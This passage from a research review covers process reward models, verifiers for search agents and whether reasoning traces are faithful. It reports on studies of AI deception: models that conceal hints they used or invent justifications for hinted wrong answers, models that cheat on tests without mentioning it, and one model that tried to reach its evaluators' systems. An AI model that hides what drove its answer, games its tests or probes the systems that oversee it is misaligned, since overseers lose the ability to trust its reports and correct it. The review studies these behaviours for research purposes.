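*ContextPRM* (2025) gives an idea of how uncertain the step labels were. It used GPT-4o-mini to relabel the same 84,098 traces under a stricter standard, which also requires each step to follow from the one before. GPT-4o-mini found a mistake in 24.7% of the traces that the old labels had marked as entirely correct. Among the traces already marked as flawed, it placed the first mistake earlier in 57.0%. These differences show that a PRM trained on another reasonable set of labels would have learned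 something quite different. They aren't error rates for the old labels, because the standard had changed and GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too.

Better labels alone seem to help only a little. In nine subjects far from mathematics, *ContextPRM* improved on a majority vote by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for an earlier PRM trained with the original labels. But *ContextPRM* changed both the labels, which now judged the link between consecutive steps, and the training input, which was limited to the question, the previous step and the current one. Either change alone added only about half a point. The new labels apparently became much more useful once the PRM was given only two steps at a time.

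Lee and colleagues also tried relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of the labels. The ordinary PRM's accuracy with 16 responses rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, slightly above the ordinary ORM's 65.4% but well below the 70.0% of the ORM with written checks. In a separate test, they randomly reversed some of the human labels in PRM800K. The ordinary PRM then performed much worse, while the PRM with written checks still performed fairly well.

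Lee and colleagues blame the problem on how they selected the training data for the PRM with written checks. They kept a check only if its verdicts agreed with the step labels, which is hard when the trace is long. Only 28% of the traces still had a usable check, compared with 51% for the ORM version, and long traces were the most likely to drop out. But relaxing the rule to keep 45% of the traces raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%, which suggests that the selection isn't the main cause, though it may contribute.

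### Training search agents with answer and step rewards

In ranking, the verifier chooses among finished responses from a fixed model. In training, the model adapts to the scores and can learn to repeat whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, as happened with the mathematics PRM in *VeriGate*. But step scores can also help training, because they can differ even when every response in a group gets the same answer reward, which gives GRPO a signal to learn from. Ranking measures neither effect, so the similar results on MMLU-Pro don't imply that the two kinds of feedback would be equally good for training.

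Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, compared them in training on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent could take up to four steps, including searches, before it had to answer. An automatic verifier checked whether the evidence it cited appeared in its sources and matched its recorded actions. This required neither a model judge nor a list of the right passages. The total reward was:

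reward = *w* × answer reward + (1 − *w*) × process reward

For the first 50 of 500 updates, *w* was 1, so only the answer counted. After that, the researchers drew a new *w* between 0 and 1 at random for each group of responses. They gave each process reward to the step that earned it.

HotpotQA also includes human annotations of the sentences that support each answer. Xu and colleagues used this gold evidence to estimate how much a nearly ideal check could add. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B on the benchmark's validation questions.

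| Training reward | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.78% |
| Gold evidence only | 47.27% |
| Answer only | 57.73% |
| Answer and a model judge's step scores | 58.28% |
| Answer and automatic evidence checks | 60.18% |
| Answer and gold evidence | 61.40% |

The automatic checks achieved about two-thirds of the gain from gold evidence. They also did better than the model judge, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored only about half a point above the answer reward alone. This may be because a simple, narrow check is harder to exploit than a judge's general assessment, but the experiment doesn't test this.

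Automatic checks gave similar gains in two further comparisons. They raised accuracy from 55.10% to 57.60% with PPO instead of GRPO, and from 63.20% to 66.67% with the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The validation set has 7,405 questions, so a gain of 2.45 points means about 180 more correct answers and is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But the researchers list only one random seed, and repeating the training could give somewhat different results.

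Rewarding the evidence alone barely improved on the untrained model, even with gold evidence. This reward didn't penalise an agent that found the right passages but gave the wrong answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found the reverse in mathematics, where a small model reached 63.73% on GSM8K with process rewards alone and 53.75% with outcome rewards alone. One likely reason is that a model that gets every step of a grade-school solution right has nearly always solved the problem.

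GRPO's reward scaling gives the evidence checks more influence than *w* suggests. Suppose four responses all have the right answer, and their process rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their equal answer rewards cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes nearly all the effect of *w*, and the advantages at the first step are about +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22 for almost any *w* below 1. A small weight on the process reward therefore gives little protection against the verifier's mistakes in such groups.

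Other experiments with agents also support adding process rewards. *ARBOR* (2026) describes search agents whose steps are scored against criteria that the system revises during training. On four sets of questions that need several searches, these agents were up to 4.2 points more accurate than agents trained only on outcomes with GRPO or its variant DAPO. The step scores created usable differences between responses in up to 42% of the groups in which every response had the same outcome.

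In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data analysis agent trained with process rewards scored higher than one trained only on outcomes, reaching 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another. The outcome-only agent's responses became much less varied after about 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising. The process-reward agent's responses stayed more varied, and it continued to improve.

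Logic problems show a similar pattern. Abductive problems require finding an explanation for given facts. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on answers alone made a model worse at these problems than it had been after pretraining. Giving 20% of the reward for steps that matched a reference solution was enough to reverse the decline.

The figures in these training experiments measure task success, not how many false statements the traces contained. CorVer and FaithRL, however, also examined the reasoning. Xu and colleagues' verifier tests only whether evidence is grounded in a source, not whether it is true.

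Some mistakes in agent tasks don't appear in any step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge traces and rewarded them only for the final verdict. The models also got better at locating the first wrong step, by 2.5 to 5.4 points on agent tasks, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper attributes this to failures caused by a missing action or too little evidence, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find. For example, an agent might read one outdated page, report it accurately and never run the second search that would have contradicted it. A verifier that checks only the steps the agent took could approve all of them.

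## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A verifier that grades steps can grade only what the model wrote or did, and the written reasoning may have little to do with how the model got its answer. Such a mismatch is a problem if the aim is for the answer to rest on good reasons, because the reasons in the text aren't the ones that produced it. If the aim is only for every written sentence to be true, the reasoning doesn't have to show how the model got its answer. A true sentence about Budapest misleads nobody, even if the model had settled on the Danube before writing it.

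Arguments for process-based feedback often mix the two aims. The table separates the main claims.

| Claim for process-based feedback | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| It removes false statements from the model's reasoning | True steps |
| It stops training from reinforcing falsehoods that come with right answers | True steps |
| It helps a developer get more right answers | Good steps that go with right answers more often than bad steps do |
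| It lets people trust an answer they can't check | A faithful trace with sound steps |
| It teaches the model to reason in ways people endorse | A faithful trace with sound steps |

The fourth claim is close to Ought's original argument about questions such as whether iron supplements help a particular person. Ought's design used a separate network for each part of the task, which helped make the trace faithful because the last network worked from what the earlier ones passed on. A single model that writes a long trace and then an answer lacks this structure, and its answer may not depend on the trace.

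### Grounded answers with ungrounded reasoning

Nie and colleagues tested small models on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, before training them with FaithRL, their method for scoring each sentence of the reasoning. Each model had the article in its prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the article supported the answer and each sentence of the reasoning. Remarks such as "Wait, I need to think" didn't count as errors.

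| Model | Answer grounded | Whole trace grounded | All key sentences grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.40% | 6.00% | 39.11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.00% | 28.35% | 52.93% |

The whole-trace figure is strict, because one ungrounded sentence is enough to fail a trace. When the DeepSeek model answered correctly, about 21% of its sentences were ungrounded. If sentences were ungrounded independently at that rate, only 6% of 12-sentence traces would have none. Some of the ungrounded sentences may also have been irrelevant to the answer.

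To find the sentences that did matter, Nie and colleagues masked one sentence at a time and measured how much less predictable the model's answer became. They took the sentence with the largest effect, found the earlier sentence that most affected that one, and repeated this until they reached the article. In 39.11% of the DeepSeek model's responses, every sentence on this path was grounded. Since 67.40% of its answers were grounded, at least 28% of its responses had a grounded answer but at least one ungrounded sentence on the path. For Qwen3-1.7B, the minimum is 39%. Such responses account for at least two-fifths of each model's grounded answers.

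Masking sentences is a better test of faithfulness than reading the trace, because it measures whether the text affects the answer. But masking always finds a most influential sentence, even when the model hardly relied on any. Nie and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached some of these answers from stored knowledge or by a shortcut.

To test whether the ungrounded sentences did harm, the researchers used the questions mentioned earlier, which GPT-5.2 wrote to trigger the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each response, the small model tried each question five times, and the researchers kept the question that the small model got wrong most often. Before training, the DeepSeek model failed 59.48% of the time on these questions and Qwen3-1.7B failed 48.75%.

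A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model has understood the material. A model that names the Danube after calling Bucharest the capital of Hungary is right about the river, but it may get the population of Hungary's capital wrong. It may make this mistake whether or not it used the sentence about Bucharest to find the river, which is a reason to want true steps even when the written reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

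The size of the failure rates is less informative, because Nie and colleagues designed the questions to mislead and kept only the one with the most failures out of every five. Selection alone could account for much of the DeepSeek result. On ordinary NewsQA questions, that model gave ungrounded answers 32.6% of the time. If it failed each new attempt independently at that rate, and the same attempts were used to choose the questions and score the model, its failure rate on the chosen questions would be about 57%. The same calculation gives only about 23% for Qwen3-1.7B, less than half its actual rate, so the chosen questions must have been harder for it than ordinary ones. Testing equally misleading questions built on grounded sentences would show how much of the difficulty came from the original mistakes.

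### Hints that models used without mentioning them

A trace can also be unfaithful by leaving things out. In 2025, Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or invented metadata that included an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Some hints were right and some were deliberately wrong. The researchers first checked that the models were using the hints, then counted how often the models mentioned them in their written reasoning.

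On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. Unfaithful traces were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space. Traces also tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

Checking each sentence for truth wouldn't catch this. Suppose a hint correctly points to the Danube, and the model follows it but writes only that Budapest is the capital of Hungary and that the Danube flows through Budapest. Both statements are true and support the answer, so every step check described so far would give the response full marks. If the hint had pointed to the Tisza, the model might have argued just as fluently for the wrong river.

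Anthropic also tested whether outcome-based training would make traces more faithful. The idea was that a model rewarded for solving hard mathematics and coding problems would come to depend on its written reasoning, and would then be more likely to mention what had influenced it. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of knowledge questions, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, so most traces still left out the hint. The experiment didn't test process-based training, so it doesn't show whether grading the steps would have done better.

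In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in most test settings its written reasoning disclosed that it had used the hint less than 2% of the time. It often invented a justification instead. For example, when asked which of four things increases cancer risk, a model might be given a hint pointing to fish and argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

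This result matters for training models to be factually correct, because a mistaken answer key also rewards wrong answers. A model trained on such a key may learn to write false arguments for its false answers. Fact-checking each sentence could catch the claims about fish, but not the model's failure to acknowledge the hint.

Anthropic described the scenarios as somewhat contrived. Real questions rarely come with planted answers, and these questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to show what it relied on. Both models are also old, and the percentages depend on how explicit an acknowledgement must be to count. The experiment is strong evidence that a convincing reasoning trace can omit what decided the answer, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often current models do this.

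### Answers that need little written reasoning

Newer models have less need to write out their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model can answer a question without writing out its reasoning, good written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it found the answer.

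On factual questions, writing can help a model remember an answer without giving the model a reason to believe it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of where Oasis played its first show. A model that answers immediately might name the same wrong venue in all eight of eight attempts. If it first writes about the band's early years in Manchester, it may recall the right venue, the Boardwalk.

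The model could have reached its answer in two ways. It might have inferred the answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. Or the answer might already have been stored, and writing about Manchester made it easier to retrieve. Only the first way can produce answers the model never learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* argues that the second is the main one.

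*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and identifies two ways reasoning helps a model recall facts. Writing out related facts primes the model to recall the answer. The extra tokens also help, regardless of their content, by giving the model more computation before it has to answer.

In many factual answers, a grader won't find that each step justifies the next. For example, it's true that Oasis came from Manchester, and this may have been useful, but it doesn't establish where the band first played. The grader can still sensibly ask whether each statement is true, but needs outside evidence to justify the answer.

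### Written reasoning compared with tool logs

When an agent uses a tool, the software around the model can keep a second record, separate from the written reasoning. For a search, this log can include the query and the page that came back. The model doesn't write the log, so it can't misreport the search there, but it can still do so in its reasoning. The table compares the two records for an agent that looks up Hungary's capital before answering the river question.

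| Question | Written reasoning | Tool log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent run a search? | The model may claim one that never happened | Recorded |
| What did the page contain? | The model may misquote it | Recorded |
| Is the page true? | Needs a separate check | Needs a separate check |
| Did the answer depend on the page? | The model may say so wrongly | Not recorded |

The log makes some falsehoods easy to catch. If a model invents a weather service and reports a temperature from it, as in experiments by Yin and colleagues, the log has no matching tool call. Xu and colleagues' automatic verifier made this kind of check by comparing an agent's cited evidence with its recorded actions. The log also remains available when a developer hides the reasoning or shows only a summary. Yu and colleagues note that an evaluator can then still inspect the tool calls and check the answer against outside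 evidence, but can't locate mistakes in the hidden steps.

Recorded actions can also reveal what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Advanced models that cheated in AISI's tests often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made a test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert, so AISI didn't have to rely on the model's account of it.

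None of this shows that an answer came from the logged evidence. An agent asked which river runs through Hungary's capital may search for the capital, receive a correct page about Budapest and answer "the Danube" from memory. Its log would look the same as that of an agent that had used the page. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. If the page instead names Szeged as the capital, an agent that relies on it should switch to the Tisza. An agent that answers from memory should still say the Danube, but so would one that notices the error and rejects the page, so the test works best with invented facts that the model can't already know.

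Process-based feedback on tool use is more reliable when it rewards recorded actions, such as opening a relevant source, than when it rewards the model's description of them. But rewarding searches without checking whether they affect the answer may train an agent to run searches it doesn't use.

### Whether an unfaithful trace can still be worth grading

Written reasoning can provide useful feedback even if it doesn't perfectly record how the model reached its answer. If bad steps appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, checking the steps gives a developer some information about whether the answer is right, even when the steps didn't produce it.

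Nie and colleagues' results support this. The table shows the share of ungrounded sentences in the models' reasoning on NewsQA, before and after training with FaithRL.

| Model | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before | 21.0% | 40.6% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, after | 7.5% | 13.9% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 8.3% | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after | 5.4% | 11.5% | 2.1 |

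Ungrounded sentences were about twice as common when the answer was wrong. If half of the untrained DeepSeek model's answers were right, and a randomly chosen sentence from one response was ungrounded, the probability that its answer was wrong would be 66% instead of 50%. Checking a sentence this way is useful when no answer key exists, but it is much weaker evidence than checking the answer itself.

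A model rewarded for its sentences might learn to write grounded ones that have no bearing on its answer. If that had happened on a large scale, sentence quality would probably have stopped predicting whether the answer was right, but the ratios fell only slightly. The judge that produced them also wasn't the verifier used in training. However, both models are very small, and a more capable model might be better at writing text that is unconnected to its answer.

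The link between bad steps and wrong answers doesn't show that one causes the other, because a confusing article could produce both. If the key sentences determined the answer, errors in them should predict wrong answers better than errors elsewhere. They were slightly better predictors in Qwen3-1.7B, where the ratio for key sentences was 2.7 before training, but not in the DeepSeek model, where it was 1.9.

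Similar evidence comes from questions that models answer from memory. *Thinking to Recall* found that answers were less often right when the reasoning contained a false fact, and that accuracy improved considerably when the researchers favoured traces that stated facts, none of them false. A developer can choose among responses this way without knowing why it works. Yu and colleagues warn, though, that when researchers only observe false facts and don't insert them, the lower accuracy may reflect the difficulty of the question or the model's lack of confidence. Extra tokens can also help by themselves, so removing a false sentence without replacing it won't necessarily improve the answer.

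In some responses, the mismatch between reasoning and answer is visible in the text. Yao and colleagues describe reasoning models whose final answers don't follow from their written reasoning, and connect this with reinforcement learning that skips supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that such training teaches a model the format of reasoning without making the answer depend on it. A verifier can catch these cases by comparing the last step with the answer, but it can't detect an invented justification that is consistent with the answer.

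*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding written reasoning steps directly may make them a less accurate account of how the model makes decisions. It adds that such training could also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check, and calls for more research on the trade-off. Even when the reasoning isn't graded, rewarding answers for looking good to a preference model may change the reasoning too, because the same parameters usually produce both.

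One possible remedy is to reward a trace for helping a reader predict the model's output. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this in a further stage of training that needs no labels and no model to judge the reasoning. This training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose traces earlier training had degraded, for example by compressing them. In models without such damage, it made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

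This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A trace that reasons from Bucharest to the Dâmbovița makes that wrong answer easy to predict, so a developer would still need a fact check. It also doesn't guarantee that the trace is faithful, since a long argument for "fish" makes that answer easy to predict even if the model took it from a hint.
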